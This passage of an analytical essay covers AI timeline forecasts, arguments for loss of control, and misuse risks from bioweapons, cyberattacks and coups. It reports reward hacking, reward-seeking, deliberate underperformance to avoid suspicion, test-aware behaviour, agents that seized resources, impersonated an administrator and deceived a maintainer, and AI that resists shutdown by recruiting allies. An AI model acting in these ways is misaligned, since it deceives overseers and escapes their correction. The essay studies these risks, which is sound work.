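| April 2026 | Automated Coder | mid-2028 | mid-2030 |
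| August 2026 | Automated Coder | November 2027 | January 2030 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | during 2027 | during 2027 |

The last change is larger than it looks, because a Superhuman AI Researcher is a harder milestone than an Automated Coder. In August, Eli Lifland gave even odds that an Automated Coder would take until 2030. Three months later, he thought a Superhuman AI Researcher would probably arrive more than two years before that.

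Lifland and colleagues infer from METR's report that AI is now making overall progress 1.7 times as fast. Attributing 80% of a 1.9-fold acceleration to AI gives about the same figure (1 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 1.72). That is five months ahead of the scenario in *AI 2027*. In August, Kokotajlo, whose forecast was the most aggressive in the group, gave less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November.

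They then made simple extrapolations of trends in taste, reported productivity and the share of research tasks that Anthropic has automated, which gave new dates from mid-2027 to mid-2028. They also kept only the simulation runs in which the speed-up reached 1.7 by November 2026, and the median date among those runs was February 2027. The median moved later when they also required a speed-up of 1.2 in May.

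The February date deserves little weight. Keeping only the runs that match an observation works well when many do. Here the matching runs came from the extreme edge of the distribution, where several assumptions have to be unusual at once, and the date depends on taking all of those assumptions as fact. An observation that was very unlikely under a model also makes the model less credible. Suppose a forecaster is 90% sure that a model is sound, and the observation has a 4% chance if the model is sound and a 30% chance if it is wrong. After the observation, the forecaster's confidence in the model should fall to about 55%. Lifland and colleagues recognise the problem and list possible reasons why the model was wrong, but reach no firm conclusion.

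There is a good case that the AI Futures Project revised its forecasts in response to evidence. It has moved them in both directions since *AI 2027* and publishes its reasons, which in the spring included new time-horizon measurements. People with no stake in the model also shared the surprise in November.

But they have been too confident in the model. In August they were encouraged that three different methods gave similar dates, but by November events seemed to fall outside the range that the most aggressive method gave as likely. All three methods used the same simulation of how AI speeds up research, so their agreement was not evidence against a mistake in it. The forecasters also seem to have reacted too slowly, since their date moved in the same direction three times in a row. A single report can move the date by more than two years, so the date is too uncertain to quote to the nearest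 month.

They may now have overreacted. If Tadepalli is right that AI accounts for less than half of the acceleration, its contribution is below 1.45 rather than 1.7. If the acceleration is closer to METR's estimate of 1.4, based on all developers' models, AI's contribution is smaller still, and the August forecasts look much less wrong.

Anthropic's results over the next year should help decide between these explanations. If it is getting the same one-time boost from reasoning models that OpenAI got in 2024, its pace should stay at about twice the old rate. If AI is driving the acceleration and the feedback loop is strong enough, the pace should keep rising as the models improve, and Cotra calculates that a simple extrapolation would then lead to superintelligence within a year. A strong loop should also speed up progress on work that a computer cannot score, where there is still little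 evidence of acceleration.

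## Loss of control: why human-level AI might not stay under human direction

Someone could know exactly when human-level AI will arrive and still have no idea whether people will be able to control it. The argument that they might lose control has five premises:

1. Developers train AI by rewarding behaviour that scores well, which is not always the behaviour they intend.
2. A capable system may therefore learn to seek a high score, or some other end that nobody intended.
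3. Almost any end is easier to achieve with more resources and without interference, so the system will tend to gather resources and resist correction.
4. It could still behave well whenever people test it.
5. Many copies of it, working quickly, could gain so much power that people could no longer stop them.

Recent experiments and incidents support the premises about training and testing fairly well. There is much less evidence for the premise about resisting correction, and hardly any for the one about gaining decisive power.

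### Christiano's and Irving's warnings

Paul Christiano helped invent reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains AI on people's ratings of its answers. Chivers says he has long believed that AI would develop fairly gradually and that people would make it safe. In his Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026, he warned of "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years" (Field, 2026, *'Sock puppets'*).

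Christiano gave more exact figures a few days later in an interview, *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026). He put the risk of a takeover within a year nearer to 10% than to 1%, and well above 10% if developers proceed without precautions that would slow them down. He sees about a one in three chance of superintelligence within the year on the current course. If nearly all the danger comes from superintelligence, the chance of a takeover once superintelligence exists would be more than 30% (0.10 / 0.33). Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, paraphrases him as giving a 50% chance of disaster if developers go as fast as they can. Christiano thinks no single current approach has a better than even chance of letting people control superintelligence. His main hope is that AI systems will find a solution themselves as they improve.

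Geoffrey Irving, a former chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute, is more pessimistic. In *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions* (2026), he gives "about a 50% chance we all die" because of smarter-than-human AI, and expects people's actions in the next two to ten years to decide the outcome. He doesn't claim the figure is precise. He chose it to convey that several basic debates about AI safety are unresolved, and he expects them to stay unresolved until it is too late to change course. But unresolved debates justify a wide range of probabilities, not just 50%.

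### Cheating

Developers cannot write down everything they want from an AI. So in reinforcement learning, a grader scores the model's attempts at tasks, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The grader may be a person, another AI or a set of automatic checks. Any of these can make mistakes, and a model that exploits a mistake can earn as much reward as one that does the job properly. Researchers call this reward hacking. In an early case, an AI playing a boat-racing game learned to go round in circles collecting points instead of finishing the race.

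Hardly anyone disputes that this happens, but its frequency varies enormously. In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which reports how often AI agents cheat across 25 scenarios:

| Model | Developer | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
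| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

The highest rate is nearly eighty times the lowest, so training does not have to produce frequent cheating. OpenAI also seems to have improved quickly. Earlier in 2026, METR found that the company's GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest detected cheating rate of any public model it had tested on its standard setup, though METR's tests differ from Gray Swan's. Even a rate of 0.8% would mean 8,000 cases in a million tasks if Gray Swan's scenarios were typical of real work.

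A low cheating rate also does not show that a model has learned the intended goal. Alex Meinke, a researcher at the AI-testing organisation Apollo Research, distinguishes reward hacking from reward-seeking, in which a model reasons about what will score well and does that (*Alex Meinke's Shortform*, 2026). Suppose a model sees how to fake its test results but does the job honestly because it thinks a grader would probably catch it. It hasn't cheated, but its honesty depends on its expecting to be caught.

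### Does training produce reward-seeking?

A reward-seeking model and a model that has learned the intended goal behave identically as long as the grader rewards what the developers want. To tell the two apart, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, trained two copies of a model on thousands of fake documents, such as news articles and company memos, about what the grader rewards and what someone else prefers. One copy learned, for example, that the grader prefers double quotation marks in computer code and users prefer single ones, while the other learned the reverse. The model is reward-seeking to the extent that each copy follows what it has learned about the grader.

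The method requires documents in which the two parties want different things. In early trials the documents described only one party's preference, and models inferred that everyone else shared it, so a model that followed the grader might have been trying to please its users. Højmark and colleagues also tested the method on models they had deliberately trained to please the grader, the users or OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, the method identified the right party each time.

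They then applied it to versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a training run that included no safety training. Across 14 coding tests, later versions followed the grader's preferences more, while the influence of the other parties changed comparatively little. In one test, the model had to break a promise to be honest with a supervisor in order to finish a task. An early version broke the promise in 40% of runs when the documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task, and in 24% when they described one that rewards honesty. For a late version, the figures were 87% and 9%. What the model had learned about the grader thus changed the odds of a broken promise by a factor of about 2 in the early version and 68 in the late one.

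The late version had broken its promise about as often before it saw any of the documents, so the experiment did not cause the 87% rate. The rate fell to 9% when the documents described a grader that rewards honesty. This is good news for a developer whose grader can recognise honesty, but it also suggests that the model would stay honest only as long as it expected a reward for it.

The result may not apply widely. The experiment used unfinished versions of o3 and tested only programming tasks. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) repeated it on Olmo 3, an open model whose developers published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. Olmo probably went through much less of this training than o3, which would fit the finding that reward-seeking grows during training. But something particular to OpenAI's training may instead have produced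 the effect in o3.

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues from four organisations, gives a theoretical reason to expect reward-seeking to spread. It describes mathematically why some traits become more common during reinforcement learning, and predicts that, for a given amount of computing power, more varied training favours strategies that work across many tasks. Suppose a developer divides 10,000 training attempts equally among 100 kinds of task. A trick that works on one kind has 100 chances to earn a reward, while a habit of working out what the grader will reward has 10,000. With 1,000 kinds of task, the trick has only ten chances, while the habit still has 10,000.

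But trying to do what the user asked also works across many tasks, so more varied training should favour both reward-seeking and following the user's request over narrow tricks. Training should favour reward-seeking over following the request where the grader makes mistakes, because reward-seeking scores better only in those cases. Better graders would reduce its advantage, and Christiano expects them to help for the next few generations of models.

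A model that reliably acts to raise its score could cause the same harm whether or not it wants anything in the human sense. Højmark and colleagues' experiment therefore provides one answer to the common objection that AI has no wants, since it measures only whether a model's behaviour changes with what it has learned about the grader. The mathematician Timothy Gowers used to rely on this objection. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* (Gowers, 2026), he counts his earlier arguments among those that come to mind first and already have well-known answers, though he remains very uncertain about the risk.

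### Resources and resistance

Suppose a system has learned to keep its scores as high as possible. It will score nothing more if its developers switch it off, and it may stop pursuing high scores if they retrain it. Extra computing power would let it try more solutions. The system therefore has a reason to resist shutdown and retraining and to gather resources, even if it doesn't fear death or like power. The same reasoning applies to most other goals, so the argument doesn't depend on guessing which unintended goal a system will learn.

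The incidents of summer 2026 are the best evidence that AI behaves like this outside thought experiments. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* (Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien, 2026) describes groups of AI agents that coordinated to cheat on tasks and to obtain resources and internet access. Moody (2026) reports that in one case, OpenAI's agents took over an old German-language wiki, used it to work together on their tasks and impersonated an administrator. In a July test by the UK AI Security Institute, an Anthropic model attacked a real software project and tried to deceive its maintainer. The institute reported that no harm resulted.

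Moody calls the word "rogue" an unhelpful anthropomorphism when applied to these agents. The objection has some force, because the model in the British test and the agents that used the wiki were working on tasks people had given them, and they gathered resources or deceived people to complete those tasks. If the premise is right, resource-seeking would begin this way, but this behavior is very different from a lasting drive for power. Yudkowsky and colleagues also mention agents that took self-sacrificial action, which is hard to explain if each was only trying to survive.

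A model that has learned to care only about its score on the current task would have little use for power that lasts beyond that task. This is one of the best reasons to doubt that misbehaviour in laboratories will develop into a takeover. However, companies are training AI on longer and longer tasks, which reward planning further ahead and keeping control of whatever the task requires. Højmark and colleagues add that a reward-seeker might eventually try to seize the reward process, and would then have a reason to keep people from taking it back. They also note that a model might please its graders as a means to some other end, such as gaining influence later. Nobody has shown that ordinary training produces a model with such long-term ambitions, so this premise is considerably less well supported than the claim that training produces reward-seeking.

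*The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025), an introduction from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is far more confident. It argues that superintelligence is very likely to pursue goals, that those goals are very likely to be the wrong ones, and that human extinction is the expected outcome of building it with anything like current methods. The experiments so far show that unintended goals can arise and that developers can sometimes reduce the resulting misbehaviour, but they do not justify its "very likely" for systems that nobody has built.

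### Behaviour under test

A company that tests models for dangerous behaviour and withholds those that fail could still release a reward-seeking model, because such a model can pass if it works out what the testers want to see. Højmark and colleagues found models doing this even when the test was for reward-seeking itself. In one example, the model concluded that it should side with users because graders would reward that answer. The examples are hand-picked, so they show that this can happen but not how often.

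Models do not always reveal this kind of reasoning. Developers can read the notes a model writes as it reasons before answering. But when Anthropic monitored Claude Opus 4.8's internal activity, it found signs in about 5% of the sampled training episodes that the model was taking a grader into account, even when neither the prompt nor the notes mentioned grading. In another case that Højmark and colleagues cite from Anthropic's documentation, a Claude Mythos model gained access to the correct answers without permission, then deliberately submitted a worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks".

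It is therefore hard to know how much to trust signs of improvement. The UK AI Security Institute later replayed its July test and reported the results in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026). Newer Claude models attacked less often, but they also remarked more often that they were in a test. They may have become better behaved, or better at recognising a test. The original model attacked no less often when told that its target was a real, unrelated person, although when asked separately it often replied that such an attack would be harmful. So at least for that model, knowing what people consider wrong did not reliably affect its behaviour.

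Two methods might catch a model that an ordinary test would miss. Anthropic found the hidden signs of grader awareness by examining the model's internal activity, and Højmark and colleagues' method avoids telling the model during the test what graders prefer. But if developers then train the model to pass one of these tests, they may teach it only what graders in that setting look for. Højmark and colleagues cite preliminary evidence that alignment training carried over less well to new situations when the model was more aware of its graders.

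### From misbehaviour to decisive power

A system that behaves badly causes a catastrophe only if people cannot stop it. According to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), Irving argues that a superintelligent system could kill everyone using four skills: hacking, persuasion, hiding its thoughts from people, and planning and coordination between agents. He considers these very close to what companies deliberately train AI to do. None of the four is a physical skill. A system with them might take power by getting people to act for it, but according to Cotra's argument about self-sufficiency, it would still need people alive to keep it running.

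Large numbers of copies could make up for a lack of superhuman ability. Suppose one copy of a human-level system needs ten Nvidia H100 chips, works five times as fast as a person and never stops. The largest known data centre, with the equivalent of 1.5 million of these chips, could run 150,000 copies. Each would do as much in a week as 21 people working 40 hours (5 × 168 / 40), so together they would match about 3.2 million full-time workers. Unlike human workers, the copies would all come from the same training, so if training left a flaw in one, the others would probably have it too.

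People would still own the chips, but they could cut the power only if they understood what was happening and agreed to act. Gibbs (2026), in *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*, reports Christiano's view that an AI could prevent this by recruiting human allies and setting people with conflicting aims against each other. If a government then tried to shut the AI down, the public might not be able to tell whether the AI was to blame, or whether the government or the technology companies were abusing it.

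AI far beyond human ability would be even harder to supervise. Field quotes the neural-network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton comparing the task to asking a five-year-old to supervise "an extremely tough adult". In *Conceptual Research on AI Safety*, the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer compares asking for human feedback on a superintelligence's decisions to asking a dog whether the family should move to Japan or Turkey. The dog can show whether it wants dinner, but even after the move it will not understand what the alternatives were. People cannot rate what they do not understand, so training on human ratings would become unreliable.

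Human-level AI might not remain at human level for long. Bensinger and colleagues give the example of the board game Go, in which AI went within a year from never beating even the weakest professionals to never losing to the best. But a program can easily play millions of games of Go against itself, while an AI has no similar way to practise a coup. It might get only one attempt, with poor information about how people would respond.

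A company that can run 150,000 copies of a model in a data centre could also use some of them to watch the rest. This works only if the watchers report what they find. The agents on the German wiki cooperated in ways their developers had not intended, so a company would be unwise to assume that copies of the same model will inform on each other. Using a different developer's model as the watcher would help if it did not share the same flaw.

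### Reasons to expect people to keep control

Today's models mostly do what people ask. In Gray Swan's results, some of the most capable models cheat least, which would not be expected if misbehaviour inevitably increased with ability. More capable models understand better what people mean, and they can help researchers find faults in other models. The reason may instead be that OpenAI and Anthropic work harder than other developers to prevent cheating, but that would also suggest that such work is effective.

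Training can also improve a model's character broadly. OpenAI researchers used reinforcement learning on realistic scenarios to reward traits such as truthfulness and willingness to accept correction, and the models improved on several tests of alignment. Samyani and Jozdien repeated this in *Beneficial Trait RL* (2026) with a small open model, GPT-OSS-20B, in a short run of about 51,000 attempts. The model improved on kinds of scenario it had not trained on, and having it play a harmful character was less likely to make it behave badly. The results were much weaker on the other models they tried. They suspect that their training data were not good enough for newer models, which also had less room for improvement. Still, the experiment shows that reinforcement learning, which can teach a model to please its grader, can also teach it better habits that extend beyond the training examples.

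Scribner reports that the International AI Safety Report 2026, which a large international group of experts prepared for governments, concluded that current systems are not capable of causing a loss of control. By Scribner's account, AI would first have to get much better at planning over long periods, hiding its actions, evading oversight, gaining access to real-world systems and resisting attempts to shut it down. The safety report came out in February, before the summer's incidents, in which agents showed some ability to hide what they did and to reach real systems. Its conclusion probably still holds, since people eventually found and stopped those agents. But Moody writes that OpenAI seems to have known about the wiki incident for many months before disclosing it, so if systems do become capable of causing a loss of control, outsiders may learn of it late.

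Yann LeCun, another neural-network pioneer, doubts the whole prospect. Scribner quotes him calling any estimate of the risk a wild guess, which would also apply to very low estimates. Scribner also quotes him calling AI doom "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust". This comparison is only partly reassuring, because many people think nuclear war is likely enough to be worth great efforts to prevent.

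People who fear a loss of control have a better reply to the evidence of good behaviour, which is that all of it comes from systems people can still supervise. In an interview that Tom Reed summarised, a safety researcher calls the companies' alignment plans plausible but points out that they have only been tested on models that are still worse than people in important respects. Methods that work on those models might fail on one that can mislead everyone who checks it. Conitzer asks whether researchers move too easily between theories of superintelligence and today's language models. This is a problem for both sides, because current models' good behaviour and their cheating on programming tests are both weak evidence of whether superintelligence will be safe or seize power.

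The evidence justifies taking the risk seriously, but it is far from enough to establish a probability of 50%. Reward-seeking and behaviour that changes under testing occur in real models, and developers have reduced some kinds of misbehaviour without showing that they have removed the cause. The strongest sceptical argument is that AI systems may never develop lasting, far-reaching goals, or that developers will learn to detect such goals while they can still correct the system.

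### How capable the AI would have to be

The premises about flawed rewards, unintended goals and behaviour under test do not require human-level AI. Models well short of that level already cheat, respond to what they have learned about graders and recognise some tests. An agent would need little more than today's abilities to resist correction during one task, but to keep it up for months while people were looking for such resistance, it would have to plan and deceive roughly as well as a skilled person.

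To gain decisive power, AI would need either superhuman ability or a very large number of human-level systems acting together. A single AI with the skills of one expert would be about as dangerous as one expert criminal, whom governments can usually contain. Millions of such AIs with a common aim might be able to overwhelm governments, especially through hacking and persuasion. Christiano has in mind AI that is much better than people at almost everything, and Irving writes about smarter-than-human systems. Their estimates therefore depend on AI continuing to improve after it reaches human level, and on people building these more capable systems before knowing how to control them.

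## Misuse: how people could turn advanced AI to mass harm

Misuse can begin with less capable AI than loss of control would require, because a person supplies the intention and does whatever the AI cannot. People could cause mass harm by using AI to make biological or chemical weapons, carry out large cyberattacks, or take and keep power. AI would remove different obstacles in each case, and it will probably become capable of doing so at different times.

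### Biological and chemical weapons

Someone who wants to cause an epidemic has to choose a pathogen, obtain materials, produce the pathogen in a form that works and release it so that it spreads, all without alerting the police. The number of deaths then depends on how quickly doctors and governments respond. AI helps most where the obstacle is knowledge, for example by explaining published science or working out why an experiment failed. It might let someone who already wants to cause an epidemic do so without expert accomplices, though it doesn't supply the materials, the practical skill or the motive.

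Making a chemical weapon involves steps similar to making a biological one, but killing more people requires more of the chemical, while a pathogen multiplies on its own. Forecasts of mass death from weapons made with AI's help therefore mostly concern biological weapons.

### Large cyberattacks

An attacker finds a weakness in software, writes code to exploit it, gets into the network, reaches the important machines, and steals, locks or destroys what is on them. All of this happens on computers, so AI could in principle do every step.

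The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests this ability on simulated company networks. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026) describes one that requires a 32-step attack, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. TechInformed's *Open-weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* reports a similar test of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot. Kimi K3 averaged 17 steps, while the leading American models averaged 28.5. The British and American agencies that ran the test judged that Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended company systems by itself if someone directed it and gave it initial access to the network. AISI's simulated networks have no staff defending them, so success on them doesn't show that a model could break into a well-defended bank.

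Breaking into computers rarely kills anyone. To cause mass deaths, an attack would have to shut down an essential service such as electricity or water over a wide area, and keep it down while engineers tried to restore it. AI helps much less with keeping the service down than with breaking in. Cyberattacks by themselves are therefore more likely to cause enormous financial losses than millions of deaths.

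### Taking power and keeping it

A coup needs many people to cooperate, and any of them can refuse or inform on the others. Suppose it needs 1,000 soldiers and officials, each of whom independently has a 1% chance of revealing the plot. The chance that none of them reveals it is about 1 in 23,000. If AI did most of the work and the plot needed only ten people, that chance would be about 90%.

*AI-enabled coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) describes three ways AI could remove the need for cooperation in a coup. Leaders could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems loyal only to them. Someone could build a secret loyalty into systems that other people then rely on. Or a few insiders could keep exclusive access to AI with superhuman ability in weapons development, strategy, persuasion and hacking. The most likely culprits are the heads of AI projects, heads of state and military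 officials, rather than terrorists.

AI could also help an existing ruler stay in power. As *AI-enabled coups* points out, even dictators rely on other people and can fall when those people stop obeying. A ruler with an AI army and an AI civil service would not face this danger, so the regime might never end.

Using AI to seize power requires much stronger AI than the other forms of misuse do. Davidson and colleagues consider systems that surpass top human experts in the fields that matter for seizing power. Someone would also have to put these systems in charge of weapons and administration, which would take time, and other people could notice and oppose it. A forecast of human-level AI is therefore a fairly good guide to when this danger begins, but a poor guide to when the dangers from pathogens and hacking begin.

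### Which dates matter

Someone who doesn't expect human-level AI until 2050 could still expect AI to help with weapons within a year or two. *AI and biological risk* forecasts specific abilities separately. Its median dates were late 2025 for AI that can help novices acquire and use biological weapons, and late 2026 for AI that can help experts develop new ones.

The second date that matters is when the ability reaches open-weight models, which anyone can download, run and modify. A company that keeps its model on its own computers can watch for misuse, ban users and improve its safeguards. AISI notes that developers permanently lose these options once they release the weights, because users can remove the safeguards and share copies.

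Open-weight models now trail closed models by a few months. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) matches each open-weight model with the first publicly available closed model that scored as well on a general index of ability. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November 2026. It was still the best open-weight model on 3 December, so the lag had grown to 93 days. Several earlier flagship models were roughly two to four months behind at release, and Amazon's Ergo, which came out on 1 December, was almost six months behind. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) gets a similar figure, 4.4 months, from the length of the tasks that models complete.

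Open-weight models seem to lag somewhat further behind closed models in hacking, but the lag has shrunk. AISI found that GLM-5.2, the most capable open-weight model at hacking in June 2026, matched closed models from four months earlier on short tasks and from almost seven months earlier on simulated networks. For most of 2025 the lag had been six to ten months. These figures count from a closed model's public release. Companies have usually had the ability in private before then, so the full delay between an ability's first appearance and its general availability is longer.

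AISI describes the lag as time for defenders to prepare, since they can use the best closed models to find and fix weaknesses before attackers have anything as good. This is the best reason to think AI might not favour attackers overall. Open-weight models can help defenders too. According to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (2026), Moonshot argues that these models let more organisations check their own software, including old systems that get little attention.

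But after finding a weakness, a defender still has to install the repair on every machine, because an attacker needs only one that was missed. Four months may be plenty for a large technology company but far too little for a hospital that runs old equipment. Defending against a pathogen takes even more physical work, since people have to test and manufacture vaccines, however quickly AI designs them.

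### Moonshot's attempt to remove hacking skills

Developers can also try to leave a dangerous ability out of an open-weight model. Moonshot removed material about cyberattacks from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro but kept general programming. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, gives the results on Moonshot's test of exploiting real software flaws:

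| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 (predecessor) | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash (rival open model) | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the cuts | 90.5% |

The cuts doubled the share of tasks that the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%, but it still beat Kimi K3 by almost 48 percentage points, compared with 57 without the cuts. Exploiting a flaw depends largely on understanding code, so a company probably can't remove much more of this skill without making the model a worse programmer. Anyone who has the weights can also train the model further on hacking material.

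Moonshot said it wanted to avoid releasing open weights that would extend the frontier of hacking ability. It achieved that, since DeepSeek's model scored higher. But one company's restraint can do little, because an attacker can download DeepSeek's model instead.

Keeping powerful AI in few hands would slow its spread to terrorists and criminals, but it could also help those few seize power. Davidson and colleagues recommend sharing the most advanced systems with several parties so that none has exclusive access. *Mythos and AI-enabled coups* argues that the spread of hacking skills is also politically dangerous, because fewer people would be needed to disrupt important systems at a critical moment. Giving several institutions access while keeping the weights private would avoid the worst of both problems, but only until somebody released an open model of similar ability.

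### A risk estimate with the wrong date in it

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* summarises a 2025 study that shows how getting dates wrong leads to wrong estimates of risk. The institute questioned 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters. Most of the experts had doctorates, and 59% had experience of both biosecurity and laboratory work.

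Experts and superforecasters estimated the chance that people would cause an epidemic in 2028 that killed more than 100,000. The median expert said 0.3%. Both groups then estimated how that chance would change if AI passed various tests by early 2026. The median expert gave 1.5% for the case where AI matched the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, which asks how to fix problems in virology experiments. The superforecasters gave similar answers for that case.

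Most participants did not expect AI to do this well until after 2030. But when the institute and SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, tested OpenAI's o3 in April 2025, it already matched the top team. The 0.3% estimate had rested mostly on the assumption that AI would still lack this ability in 2028. By the experts' own reasoning, the right figure was 1.5%, five times as high. Over five years, a yearly risk of 0.3% adds up to 1.5%, and a yearly risk of 1.5% adds up to 7.3%. The whole increase comes from correcting the date at which AI gained this ability, without any new information about terrorists or viruses.

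This doesn't establish that the true risk is 1.5%. Several months after o3's result, the institute asked a different group of 77 forecasters a very similar question about 2028, and the median answer was again 0.3%. They may not have known about the result, or may have thought the test mattered less than the earlier experts did. The earlier experts' answers are also hard to reconcile. The median expert put the yearly risk at 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make a living influenza virus, which is lower than the figure for a good score on a written test. The experts may have taken a high test score as a sign that many other abilities would follow by 2028. Even so, their estimates of how much each ability would change the risk look much rougher than the decimals suggest.

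In the study's influenza scenario, the median estimate fell from 1.25% to 0.4% if governments required the leading models to have closed weights, companies protected them against jailbreaking (tricking a model into ignoring its safety rules), and major economies required makers of synthetic DNA to screen their customers and orders. Together, these measures would remove about nine-tenths of the added risk.

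Keeping model weights closed can no longer do much to prevent misuse of abilities at the level of o3. On general tests, the best open-weight model now matches closed models released more than a year after o3, so it has very probably passed o3 in virology too. Closed weights can still protect against newer abilities until open-weight models catch up. Protection against misuse of older abilities depends more on screening DNA orders, which works whichever model a customer has used. The Belfer Center at Harvard recommends universal screening, with a central system that can recognise a suspicious order split into fragments.

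### Whether knowledge is enough

Sceptics say that tests like these measure the wrong thing, because making a pathogen takes materials and practical skill that no chatbot can provide. In *The Reality of AI and Biorisk*, Peppin, Reuel and colleagues (2024) argued that determining whether AI increases the risk requires both a sound account of how it would do so and a reliable way to test that account.

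*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the best test so far of whether AI helps novices with laboratory work in biology. In the summer of 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience had eight weeks to complete tasks that resemble the steps of building a virus from its genetic sequence. Everyone could use the internet, and a randomly chosen half could also use the leading AI models without the usual safety filters. Of the people with AI, 5.2% completed the core tasks, compared with 6.6% of those without it. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

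This surprised the 77 forecasters. Parry, Williams and colleagues report in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* that the median forecaster predicted 27% of the people with AI would succeed. Virologists were the furthest off, at 40%, and superforecasters the closest, at 16%. Experts had expected AI to do well on the written test much later than it did, and to be much more useful in a laboratory than it was. After learning the result, the forecasters lowered their median estimate of the risk in 2028 from 0.3% to 0.2%.

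The trial doesn't rule out a moderate effect. Only nine people completed the core tasks, four with AI and five without, so chance could easily hide a difference. People with AI got further in 21 of the 22 steps tracked. Combining all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimate that AI makes success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The models are also well over a year old and often gave wrong answers on the DNA design task, a kind of mistake that newer models should make less often.

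*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) found a much larger effect on work done at a computer, where AI raised novices' accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. This shows that beginners can get expert knowledge out of a model, which some sceptics had doubted. But the laboratory trial suggests that knowledge was not the main thing beginners lacked. The larger danger, which trials on novices can't measure, may come from people who already have laboratory training and need help with only one or two difficult steps.

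Parry and colleagues also asked how the risk would change if a later trial found that 25% of novices with AI succeeded, compared with 5% of those without it. The median estimate for 2028 rose from 0.3% to 0.7%. A fivefold gain in novices' success little more than doubled the estimated risk, presumably because much of the risk comes from accidents, trained scientists and governments. The forecasters expected a success rate with AI of only 7% in 2026 and 11% in 2030, though these forecasts could be too low if AI's practical help improves as fast as its test scores have.

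### The survey of 272 experts

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), a survey by MIT FutureTech and the University of Queensland, gives much higher figures. In it, 272 experts estimated the harm from 24 AI risks between late 2025 and late 2030. They answered in three rounds and could revise their answers after reading one another's reasons. They included academics, policymakers, staff of government AI safety institutes and people who manage AI risks at banks and other large companies.

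The average expert gave these chances of a catastrophe within the five years:

| Risk | If nobody adds safeguards | With practical, cost-effective safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21% | 12% |
| Concentration of power | 18% | 11% |

"Weapons and cyberattacks" covers only deliberate use by people. It overlaps with "Dangerous capabilities," which also includes accidents and AI that pursues unintended goals. Without new safeguards, 18 of the 24 risks reached at least 10%. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* notes that a 10% chance of catastrophe in five years would be intolerable under most established risk management frameworks.

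The survey defines catastrophe broadly, as more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in damage, or civilisation-scale harm to something like democracy or privacy. Hurricane Katrina did over $100 billion of damage and killed fewer than 2,000 people. An expert who expects a very expensive computer virus could therefore give the same answer as one who expects a plague. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that the thresholds may not be equivalent, and that experts may have focused on one kind of harm over others, for example if financial losses were easy to quantify.

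This probably explains most of the gap with the biological forecasts. Even a yearly risk of 1.5% adds up to only 7.3% over five years, and the death threshold for those epidemics is only a tenth as high. The survey also reports averages, which a few very high answers can pull up, while the Forecasting Research Institute reports medians.

One also cannot add up the 18 risks to get an overall chance of catastrophe. If they were independent and each had a 10% chance, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 85%, but the experts did not estimate this combined chance, and the risks share causes. The survey is good evidence that many people who work on AI risks expect serious misuse to be possible before 2030, with or without human-level AI, but weak evidence about how many people would die.

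### From mass harm to extinction

An epidemic that kills 100,000 people kills about one in 80,000 of those alive. A million deaths, the survey's threshold, is one in 8,000. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, a catastrophe meant the death of a tenth of humanity, 800 times as many people. To cause extinction, an attack would also have to reach isolated communities and defeat every measure survivors took to protect themselves. Very few people would want that, since most attackers have a country, a cause or a family that they hope will survive.

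People who worry about extinction reply that these thresholds are minimums, so a forecast for "more than 100,000 deaths" includes a small chance of something far worse. AI that can help experts develop new pathogens may increase that chance, and a single attacker who doesn't care whether anyone survives would be enough. This is a good reason not to treat the risk of extinction as zero. But most epidemics that pass the threshold would stop far short of killing everyone, so a yearly risk of 0.2% or 1.5% for a large epidemic doesn't imply a high risk of extinction.

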